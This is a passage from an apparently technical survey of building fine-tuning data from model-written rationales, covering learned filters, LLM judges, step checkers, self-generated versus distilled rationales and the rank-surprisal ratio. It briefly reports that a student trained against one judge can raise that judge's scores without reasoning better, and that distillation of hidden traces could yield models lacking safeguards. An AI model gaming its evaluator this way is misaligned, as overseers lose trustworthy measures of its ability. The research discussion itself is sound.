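A developer can also filter rationales with a small model trained to imitate human judgments of them. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T0-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict how three crowd workers had judged each of GPT-3's five explanations for a question. The table shows how often each method picked an explanation that all three workers accepted.

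| Way of choosing one of five explanations | CommonsenseQA | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability under GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Best possible choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

A filter trained on only about 5,000 individual judgments did nearly as well on CommonsenseQA, at 57.4%. The chosen explanations added more new information and supported the answer better than GPT-3's default ones. Workers preferred them to the human explanations in ECQA 70.1% of the time, up from 45.7% before filtering.

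This filter learns what readers find acceptable, which is closer to plausibility than to validity. A version given only the explanation, without the question or answer, still chose an accepted one 47.3% of the time, so much of what it learned must be about how explanations are written. *ZARA* (Chen, Yen and colleagues, 2023) avoids collecting new judgments by treating plausibility as a natural language inference problem.

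*P2S* (2026) scores answer-shown rationales without human labels, using log p(y | x, r), the log-probability of the correct answer y given the input x and the rationale r. A rationale that doesn't lead to the correct answer gets a low score. But, as with probabilistic anchoring, a very high score may only mean that the rationale reveals the answer.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model prompted to assess a rationale. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prompts its judge to mark a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even if the final answer is correct, and to identify the earliest flawed step. The prompt lists errors such as guessing, skipped steps and misused theorems.

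Mang and colleagues measured how well this kind of judging works on solutions with correct answers. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with those of their human annotators on the 859 solutions:

| Human verdict | Gemini accepted | Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (555) | 462 | 93 |
| Unsound (304) | 9 | 295 |

Gemini rejected 97% of the unsound solutions, but also 17% of the sound ones. Keeping only the solutions it accepted would cut the unsound share from 35% to 2%. A developer with plenty of samples can reasonably accept losing one sound rationale in six.

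Smaller judges did much worse. Mang and colleagues scored three of them by F1, which combines the share of unsound solutions a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are justified. A perfect judge scores 1, and the Gemini results above work out to 0.85. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to grade solutions against a checklist for each problem scored 0.69. A model of the same size without this training scored 0.55 when given a list of common flaws, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to score individual steps scored 0.38. In Wang and colleagues' tests, even GPT-4o did not detect false positives reliably.

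Models vary greatly in how well they judge their own rationales. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write a right answer with a deliberately flawed rationale, then asked each model whether its rationale was valid. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. A low score could mean that the model missed the flaw or that it failed to write a flawed rationale. GPT-4o scored perfectly here but did poorly in Wang and colleagues' work, which suggests that deliberate flaws are easier to spot than natural ones.

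Fluent writing can also mislead judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges overrate wrong answers that come with fluent reasoning, and that polished but misleading reasoning can fool strong judges too. This is a particular concern when the generator was shown the answer, since it wrote the rationale to support that answer.

Developers shouldn't use the same judge to filter the data and evaluate the student. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point about judges that supply training rewards, and warns that even using a judge from the same model family makes the final test circular. A student trained to score well with one judge may get higher scores from that judge without reasoning any better.

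### Checking each step

A step-level checker looks for the first wrong step instead of giving one overall verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes under-critical checkers, which accept a bad step, from over-critical ones, which reject a good step. A checker can also detect that a solution is wrong but misidentify the step where it goes wrong.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu et al., 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as step-level checkers on PRMBench, which contains solutions with redundant steps, invalid steps or missing conditions. The models classified 70% to 82% of steps correctly and found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases. Giving them the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. These were mostly small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better, but a developer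 who uses a cheap checker should expect it to miss many errors.

*ClawTrack* (2026) collects records of AI agents at work and keeps a record for training only if the outcome is correct and a judge gives the process an average score of at least 0.65.

Software can check some steps exactly, for example by recomputing every equation in a math rationale or running tests on code. But a rationale can pass such checks and still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) identifies six kinds of error in a small model's math solutions. In the paper's printed examples, recomputing the equations would expose only one kind, a wrong calculation. The others, such as multiplying instead of dividing or using the wrong number from the problem, lead to equations that are arithmetically correct.

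Formal verification goes further by having the generator write a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues considered translating ordinary mathematics into such a language a major obstacle, though models have since become much better at it. The computer also checks only the formal proof, so a rationale in English still needs a check that it makes the same argument. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes a middle course by having a model rewrite a proof as separate modules, then checking each one. These methods don't help much with the grapes question, which has no formal version.

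### What filtering gains and loses

Bad rationales can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if fine-tuning is the last stage of training. Misra and colleagues inserted errors into human-written GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a base model, on the results. With two attempts per problem, the model got at least one right answer on 43.6% of problems after training on clean solutions, but on only 13.8% when every training solution contained an error. These figures are averages over several kinds of error, including sound reasoning with a wrong final answer, so they don't isolate the effect of false positives.

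The damage almost disappeared after GRPO, which brought accuracy to about 60% regardless of how many errors the fine-tuning data contained. Fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with wrong arithmetic and then applying GRPO gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning mainly teaches the form of a solution. If this holds beyond one small model and one dataset, strict filtering matters less when reinforcement learning will follow.

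Checking the reasoning during reinforcement learning can still help. Mang and colleagues rewarded a model according to a checklist for each problem instead of its final answer alone. On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which it found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the checklists and verified the solutions, so its verdicts could have been biased toward the model trained on those checklists. But in the comparison with human annotators, Gemini rejected similar shares of sound solutions from the models with and without this training (17% and 16%), so such bias probably doesn't explain the gain.

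Filtering can also remove useful examples. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The full set gave better results on two math competitions, 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT 2025. The filter had mostly removed long traces on hard problems, which contained useful habits such as checking and self-correction. However, the full set was also more than twice as large. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about two problems.

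*Shape of Thought* (2025) likewise found that training on a stronger model's traces with wrong answers could work better than training on correct human solutions. It attributes this to the traces' style, which may be more familiar to the student model.

These results don't show that false positives are harmless, because none of the experiments removes only the unsound rationales with correct answers while keeping the number and difficulty of the questions the same. Until someone does this, a sensible compromise is to keep the best-scoring rationale for each question instead of applying one threshold to the whole dataset. *CoT-Self-Instruct* notes that a single threshold changes the mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics.

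### How many rationales to check by hand

A hand-checked random sample shows how many false positives remain. If their true share is p and the estimate should be within e of it 95% of the time, the required sample size is approximately

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

| True share of false positives | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 385 |
| 30% | 325 | 900 |
| 50% | 385 | 1,070 |

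The size of the full dataset hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. A developer who doesn't know the rate in advance can check about 400 rationales and estimate it to within 5 percentage points, whatever it is. Mang and colleagues paid their annotators $27.50 an hour, so at five minutes per rationale this would cost about $900. Each rationale should come from a different question, since rationales for the same question often share a mistake.

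A judge can extend the estimate to a larger sample, but its raw count can be misleading. Gemini rejected 45% of Mang and colleagues' solutions, although only 35% were unsound. If a hand-checked sample shows how often the judge catches unsound rationales and how often it rejects sound ones, the developer can correct the count:

true share = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

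With Gemini's numbers, this gives (0.452 − 0.168) / (0.970 − 0.168) ≈ 35%. The two error rates have to come from the same kind of task, because a judge that works well on competition math may miss most of the bad rationales for questions about grapes.

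## A model's own rationales compared with a stronger model's

A developer can have the student write its own rationales, as GPT-J did in STaR, or take them from a stronger model, which researchers call distillation. A fair comparison fine-tunes the same student on the same questions in the same way and changes only the generator. Few experiments manage this, because a new generator usually brings other changes with it:

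| | Stronger generator | The student itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: share of kept rationales that are sound | Usually higher | Usually lower |
| Coverage: share of questions with at least one kept rationale | Higher for the same number of attempts | Lower, especially on hard questions |
| Familiarity: low average surprisal for the student | Depends on the generator's style | High |
| Cost of each rationale | Usually higher | Usually lower |

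For the grapes question, both models would probably reach "grocery cart", so coverage would hardly matter. The comparison would depend on whether the reasons are sound and how closely the wording resembles the student's own. But if the student never solves an olympiad problem, it has no correct rationale of its own to learn from. Compute also affects coverage, since one attempt by a large model may use as much compute as several by a small one.

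### The case for a stronger generator

Researchers used large models to write rationales for small ones well before reasoning models appeared. Ho, Schmid and Yun described large models as "reasoning teachers" in 2022. A year later, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues reported that small models trained this way could outperform larger ones with less training data. The usual explanation for such results, which Ren, Wu and Liu describe in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), is that large models write out more of the reasoning than human annotators do. But a small model's success with a large model's rationales doesn't show that its own would have worked less well.

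DeepSeek later applied the idea on a much larger scale. It fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 outputs from R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*). On AIME 2024, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 9.3%.

DeepSeek also gave the base model Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it learned from its own attempts. The table compares it with the 32-billion-parameter student that learned from R1:

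| Test | Learned from its own attempts | Learned from R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The two models also differed in their training questions and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the rationales. But the gap was widest on AIME and narrowest on the easier MATH-500, as one would expect if the model's own attempts rarely solved the hardest problems. In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, though a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did reach 22.3%.

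Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) make a closer comparison in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten student models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with rationales from several generators. One student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also a generator. It averaged 59.3% over five math tests after training on its own short rationales, and 73.0% after training on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size.

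In this case the stronger generator was no larger than the student. It was stronger because it had learned to reason at length, checking its work and changing its approach. The student's own short rationales could not demonstrate this kind of reasoning.

### More attempts from a smaller model

Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked what happens when both generators have the same computing budget. Generating one token takes about 2P arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters. If a model writes S rationales of W tokens for each of n questions, the total cost is

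C = n · S · W · 2P

If two models have the same budget and write rationales of the same length, then

S_small / S_large = P_large / P_small

The generators were the pretrained Gemma2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the 9B model could make three attempts with the compute the 27B model needed for one.

Whether this helps depends on how much the models' solve rates differ. Suppose the 27B model solves a problem 30% of the time. If the 9B model solves it 15% of the time, three attempts give it a 1 − 0.85³ = 39% chance of at least one success, so it is more likely to supply a rationale than one attempt by the 27B model. If the 9B model solves it only 5% of the time, its chance over three attempts is 14%, and the 27B model is the better source.

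On MATH, three attempts by the 9B model covered 11% more problems than one attempt by the 27B model and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. With 30 attempts by the 9B model and 10 by the 27B model, the 9B model covered 6% more problems and gave 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its false-positive rate was 7% higher in a human check of 50 solutions from each model. That sample is too small to establish such a small difference, but an automatic check of 500 showed a similar trend.

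Bansal and colleagues then fine-tuned three students on each set of rationales, for the same number of steps. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy from using the 9B model's rationales instead of the 27B model's:

| Student | MATH, 3 attempts vs. 1 | MATH, 30 vs. 10 | GSM8K, 3 vs. 1 | GSM8K, 30 vs. 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 0 |
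| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Gemma2-9B therefore learned at least as much from its own rationales as from those of a model three times its size. The gains are modest, since a relative gain of 3.8% is about 1.5 points for a student that scores 40%.

Gemma2-27B learned less from its own rationales than from the weaker model's, which is more surprising because Bansal and colleagues had expected its own to be more familiar to it. Coverage and variety seem to have mattered more than familiarity. All three students did worse when the researchers kept only one correct solution per problem from the 9B model's 30 attempts, and worse still when the 9B model made only one attempt per problem. The 9B model's rationales contained more false positives, but students trained on them reached right answers through wrong reasoning no more often than the others, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

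The outcome reverses when both models generate the same number of rationales. With one attempt each, students trained on the 9B model's data did worse than those trained on the 27B model's. Singh and colleagues had also found that distillation from a larger model worked better than self-training. Bansal and colleagues attribute that result to equal sample counts, which gave the larger model more compute.

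The smaller model's advantage also depends on having known answers to filter its solutions against. More than 65% of the Gemma2 models' unfiltered solutions were wrong. When Bansal and colleagues trained on all of them, or filtered them with a language model instead of the known answers, the 27B model's data was slightly better than the 9B model's. Results on programming problems were mixed. The 9B model, with 30 attempts per problem, solved about the same share of problems as the 27B model did with 10. Gemma-7B learned more from the 27B model's solutions, but Gemma2-9B learned more from its own.

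A second experiment compared generators at equal cost. In August 2024, output from Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much as output from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the researchers compared one solution per problem from Pro with 35 from Flash. Flash covered 81% of the problems and Pro 61.1%, and training on Flash's solutions instead of Pro's improved students' results by 10.9% to 31.6%. Five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of Pro's price, still gave gains of 5.7% to 19.1%. But one attempt per problem is an unusually small budget, and Pro would cover more problems with more attempts.

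The formula's assumption of equal length no longer holds when one generator is a reasoning model. With different lengths, the ratio becomes

S_small / S_large = (P_large · W_large) / (P_small · W_small)

If the 27B model wrote traces ten times as long as the 9B model's rationales, the 9B model could make 30 attempts with the compute used for one trace. But the traces might contain methods that no number of short rationales would include, as in the comparison between QwQ and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

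### The student's own wording

Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording of the rationales. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, including ECQA's human explanations for CommonsenseQA.

| Source of the rationales | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
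| People | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral, correct answers only | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| People, rewritten by Mistral | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Mistral, corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |

Training Mistral on human solutions barely improved its GSM8K score, while training on GPT-4's raised it by 18 points. Training on human answers also harmed its other skills more. Mistral scored 25.8% on GSM8K after training on the human explanations in ECQA, compared with 46.2% after training on GPT-4's.

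Ren and colleagues had Mistral attempt each question five times and kept one of the correct attempts at random. These rationales worked better than human ones in mathematics but much worse on ECQA, where the researchers found many that reached the right option without sound reasoning. By contrast, they gave GPT-4 the correct option before it wrote its ECQA explanations, so it did not have to guess.

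Mistral's rewrites of the human solutions give some evidence for the familiarity explanation. Mistral reworded solutions written by people, so no stronger model was involved. Rewriting raised the GSM8K score from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though only 73.7% of the rewrites still had the right answer and were kept for training. On MATH algebra, only 24% were kept. Training on those rewrites gave 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems.

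But rewriting can also add missing steps, which might help for a different reason. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of detail by asking GPT-4 for longer, step-by-step solutions to GSM8K. The average length rose from 180 to 283 tokens, and Mistral's score fell from 59.7% to 57.4%. Extra detail therefore doesn't help beyond a certain point, although human-written solutions may still have too little detail.

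A better test of familiarity changes the wording but keeps the meaning. GPT-4 paraphrased its own solutions, and the researchers sorted the versions by Mistral's perplexity before training. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal (using natural logarithms), so a lower value means more familiar text.

| GPT-4's wording | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More familiar to Mistral | 60.0% | 30.3% | 72.2% |
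| Less familiar to Mistral | 54.7% | 23.1% | 70.2% |

On GSM8K, the perplexities were 2.20 and 5.58. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases showed the same pattern, with 58.6% for familiar wording and 49.4% for unfamiliar wording. Unfamiliar paraphrases may also be clumsier, so lower quality could explain part of the difference.

For the last row of the first table, Mistral wrote solutions and GPT-4 corrected them with as few changes as possible. The results were nearly the same as with GPT-4's own solutions, and slightly better on algebra. On GSM8K, the corrections closed 11 points of the 15-point gap between Mistral's unaided rationales and GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have helped there mainly by providing correct solutions to questions that Mistral got wrong, and less by writing in a better way.

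### When the strongest generator teaches less

A student may also be too small to learn from a strong generator. Li and colleagues compared rationales from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and separately compared QwQ's long traces with short rationales from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five math tests, and all the students are instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Student size | From the 72B model | From the 3B model | Long traces | Short rationales |
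|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 20.4% | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5B | 32.2% | 33.0% | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3B | 39.7% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 42.3% | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32B | 59.5% | 53.0% | 73.0% | 59.3% |

The two smallest students learned more from the 3B model than from the 72B model. The 3B student did about equally well with its own rationales and the 72B model's. The 0.3-point difference is smaller than the effect of one problem in AMC 2023, a 40-problem test that is one of the five used. Students of 7B and above did better with the larger generator and with long traces.

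Li and colleagues also found that small base models had even more trouble learning from long traces and large generators than small instruction-tuned models did. A 1.5B model specialized in mathematics had less trouble than a general model of the same size, so the researchers suspect that small students lack the knowledge needed to follow the steps. Training the 3B student on one long trace for every four short rationales brought its score to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone.

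Model size is only part of the explanation. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) paired eleven reasoning models (the generators) with five base models (the students). Each generator wrote a trace for each of the same 5,000 math problems, and the researchers fine-tuned each student on each generator's set. They repeated the process three times and averaged the results over four math tests. The rows are ordered by the generators' own scores on these tests.

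| Generator | Own score | Student Qwen-3-14B | Student Llama-3.1-8B | Student Qwen-2.5-7B | Student Qwen-3-4B | Student Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
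| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | **28.2** | 51.8 | **61.9** | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | **77.4** | 27.1 | **52.0** | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | **52.0** | 61.2 | **34.2** |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

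Qwen-2.5-7B scored 47.3 after training on rationales from DeepSeek-R1 and 52.0 after training on rationales from Qwen-3-8B, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored higher than Qwen-3-8B (91.1 versus 82.5). Magistral-Small had the lowest score of any generator, but all five students learned more from its rationales than from those of GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 17 points higher.

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between generators' own scores and their students' scores, calculated from the table, is about 0.5 when the student is Qwen-3-14B, 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2 for Qwen-3-4B, and close to zero for Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B. A generator's test score is therefore a weak guide to the score of the largest student and no guide to the scores of the two Qwen-2.5 students.

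The pair closest to self-generation is Qwen-3-4B-Thinking as the generator and the base model Qwen-3-4B as the student, which appear to be two training stages of one model. The student scored 61.9 with this generator, its best result and three points higher than with the much larger Qwen-3-30B-Thinking. But Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was also the best generator for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family, so shared origins can't fully explain its success.

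### Testing the explanations

Qwen-2.5-7B learned less from DeepSeek-R1 than from Qwen-3-8B. With correctness and coverage ruled out, the remaining explanation is the text of the traces and how well each student can learn from it. R1 is the more accurate model, so its traces were very probably right more often, and Yang and colleagues used the same 5,000 problems for every generator.

Familiarity accounts for some of this. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average surprisal was 0.65 for Qwen-3-8B's traces, 0.83 for R1's and 1.36 for GPT-OSS-20B's, and the student's scores fell in the same order. But Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest surprisal of the six sets that Yang and colleagues compare for this student, 0.55, and the student scored more than four points lower with them than with Qwen-3-8B's. Very familiar text may contain little that the student doesn't already know. Yang and colleagues therefore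 propose the rank-surprisal ratio, a measure that favors traces that are informative but still within the student's reach.

This also helps reconcile their results with Ren and colleagues' experiment. Paraphrasing changes the wording but not the mathematical content, so a student trained on the more familiar wording still gets the same information. When a different model generates the rationales, both the content and the wording change, and the rationales most familiar to the student may also give it the least new information.

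Li and colleagues' explanation that weak students need simpler rationales fits only some of the pairs. It fits Qwen-3-14B, for which R1 was among the three best generators, and Qwen-2.5-3B, for which R1 was only seventh. But Llama-3.1-8B, which never scored above 28.2, did almost as well with R1 as with any other generator, so low ability alone doesn't prevent a student from learning from a very strong model.

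The amount of data may matter too. DeepSeek fine-tuned its students on 800,000 traces, while Yang and colleagues used 5,000. A student may need more than 5,000 traces to adapt to an unfamiliar style, but neither experiment tested this by varying the number of traces.

### Where each source does better

The student's own rationales are a good choice when the student can already solve most of the questions within a few dozen attempts and known answers are available to check its answers against. The Gemma2 results support this for base models, though the stronger model in that comparison was only three times the student's size. The advantage should be greatest where attempts take little compute and answers are hard to guess, as in mathematics.

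A July 2026 study by the company CTGT found something similar in financial reasoning. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report that a self-distilled model scored the same as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. This shows that a stronger generator isn't always worth its price, though one domain at one company is thin evidence for a general rule.

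A stronger generator is better when the student rarely solves the questions, when each question gets only one attempt, or when there are no labels to filter with. It is also safer for multiple-choice questions, where the student's lucky guesses would otherwise enter the training data.

In a third situation, the student can solve the questions but has never learned to reason at length. Reasoning models are then the better source of rationales, provided the student is large enough to learn from them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, students became large enough somewhere between 3 and 7 billion parameters. That threshold is for Qwen2.5 and may be lower for newer models, since Qwen-3-4B learned well from several reasoning models in 2026. Among reasoning models, it is often better to first try a smaller one whose style is close to the student's than the one with the highest score.

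These recommendations are less certain for a base student that writes short rationales from a few-shot prompt. Yang and colleagues used base students, but all their generators were reasoning models. In Li and colleagues' main results, both the students and the generators had already been trained beyond the base stage. Bansal and colleagues trained a base model on its own rationales, but compared them only with those of another base model. A direct comparison between a base model's few-shot rationales and a current reasoning model's traces would need to use the same questions for both and account for the traces being much longer.

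### Reasoning that providers withhold

The strongest model may not be usable as a generator, because many leading providers hide their models' full reasoning and return only the answer, sometimes with a short summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety, out of concern that another developer could use them to train a model with the same abilities but without the same safeguards.

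OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security tasks to test how much exact reasoning traces matter. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. The advantage remained after fine-tuning was followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning.

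Summaries can still teach a student a great deal. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained models to carry out long tasks from a stronger model's actions, leaving the space for reasoning empty. To keep the student from losing its own way of reasoning, they added a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. In use, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the stronger model. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B completed in AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps:

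| What Qwen3-4B learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B, with short summaries of its reasoning | 35% |
| Visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, with the summaries its provider returns | 48% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, training on GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs and summaries raised the same student's score from 3% to 28%. These results are compatible with OpenAI's, since Kopiczko and colleagues show that summaries are much better than no reasoning, while OpenAI found that exact traces are better than summaries. Kopiczko and colleagues' tasks also involve many actions, which reveal part of the method even when the reasoning is hidden, whereas a multiple-choice answer such as "grocery cart" reveals almost nothing about how a model reached it.

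For most developers, the practical alternative to self-generated rationales is therefore a model with downloadable weights, because they can read and keep its full reasoning. They can also have an open model write reasoning that leads to a closed model's answer, but this has the same problems as generating rationales with the answer shown.

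## Choosing and adapting rationales for a given student

The most reliable way to choose a generator is to fine-tune the student on rationales from each candidate and compare the results, but this is slow. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of 55 generator-student pairs, one run with a 7-billion-parameter student took about seven hours on eight GPUs. Trying all eleven generators on that student would take roughly 600 GPU-hours. Several other tests use less compute because they need only the student before fine-tuning and a sample of each generator's text.

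### Why average surprisal fails at both ends

The simplest test is average surprisal. A developer runs each rationale through the student, records the surprisal of every token and picks the source with the lowest average. This works when only the wording differs, as in the paraphrasing experiment with Mistral. It works less well when different models wrote the rationales, as Magistral-Small's familiar but less useful traces showed. The table gives the figures for all six sets of traces that Yang and colleagues compare for Qwen-2.5-7B:

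| Generator | Student's score after training | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 52.0 | 0.65 | 2.89 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 50.0 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| Nemotron-Super | 48.3 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.6 | 0.55 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.3 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.7 | 1.36 | 3.83 |

The two most familiar sources came third and fourth, and the least familiar came last.

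Fine-tuning on text the student already predicts well teaches it little. If the student gives the next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is 0.8 for a token at 20% but only 0.01 for one at 99%. Nemotron-Super's traces contain many phrases like "But the problem doesn't mention", in which nearly every token was already the student's top prediction.

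Very unfamiliar text produces large updates to the student, but many of these updates teach it the wrong things. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) examines "confident conflicts", places where the student is nearly certain of one token and the training text has another. For Qwen3-1.7B, these conflicts were common in math solutions written by the larger Qwen3-8B and rare in its own solutions. Many involved spaces, line breaks, digits and formatting symbols. Training on such text overwrites behavior that already worked, which can make the student worse at unrelated tasks.

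### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues looked for text that the student wouldn't have written but still finds plausible. They measure plausibility by rank. A token's rank is 1 plus the number of tokens to which the student gives a higher probability, so its top prediction has rank 1. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top if the student is undecided among many options. For a rationale with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the rank-surprisal ratio is

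RSR = Σₜ min(rank of rₜ, 100) / Σₜ surprisal of rₜ

A lower score is better. The limit of 100 stops a few bizarre tokens from dominating the sum. The table below shows the calculation for three four-token phrases. The numbers for the first two are invented. The third phrase comes from GPT-OSS-20B, and Yang and colleagues measured its ranks and surprisals on Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Phrase | Ranks | Surprisals | Ratio |
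|---|---|---|---|
| "So the answer is" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 | 4 / 0.40 = 10 |
| (A cart) "holds the unpaid groceries" | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1.8, 0.6, 2.7, 2.4 | 10 / 7.5 = 1.3 |
| "Check no extra trick" | 153, 504, 18, 1,414 | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91, 10.69 | 318 / 32.5 = 9.8 |

The first phrase scores badly because its surprisal is close to zero, and the third scores badly because its ranks are very high. A whole rationale mixes all these kinds of text, so the six sources above differ by only about one point.

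Across the five students, the ratio's Spearman (rank) correlation with results after training averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, 0.52 for a language model's rating of quality, and 0.33 for the share of correct answers. Even a crude score based on length and on words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore" reached 0.65, higher than surprisal. The ratio worked just as well when the researchers computed it from 200 traces per generator instead of 5,000.

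The correlation of 0.86 may be somewhat inflated, because a rank limit of 100 may suit these eleven generators unusually well. The correlation falls to 0.70 with a limit of 50 and to 0.82 with a limit of 500. The ratio is also less specific to the student than its definition suggests. When Yang and colleagues computed it with Qwen-3-14B and used the result for all five students, the correlation was still 0.79.

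The ratio can also pick individual rationales. For each of 5,000 problems, the researchers had 33 traces, three from each generator, and kept one. The scores are averages over four math tests:

| How they chose the traces | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.1 | 27.9 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 70.2 |
| Lowest surprisal | 23.5 | 28.9 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 73.4 |
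| Highest quality rating | 25.6 | 32.8 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 73.4 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 28.5 | 34.8 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 78.6 |
| Best single generator | 28.2 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 61.9 | 77.4 |
| No selection, 55,000 traces | 41.5 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 72.7 |

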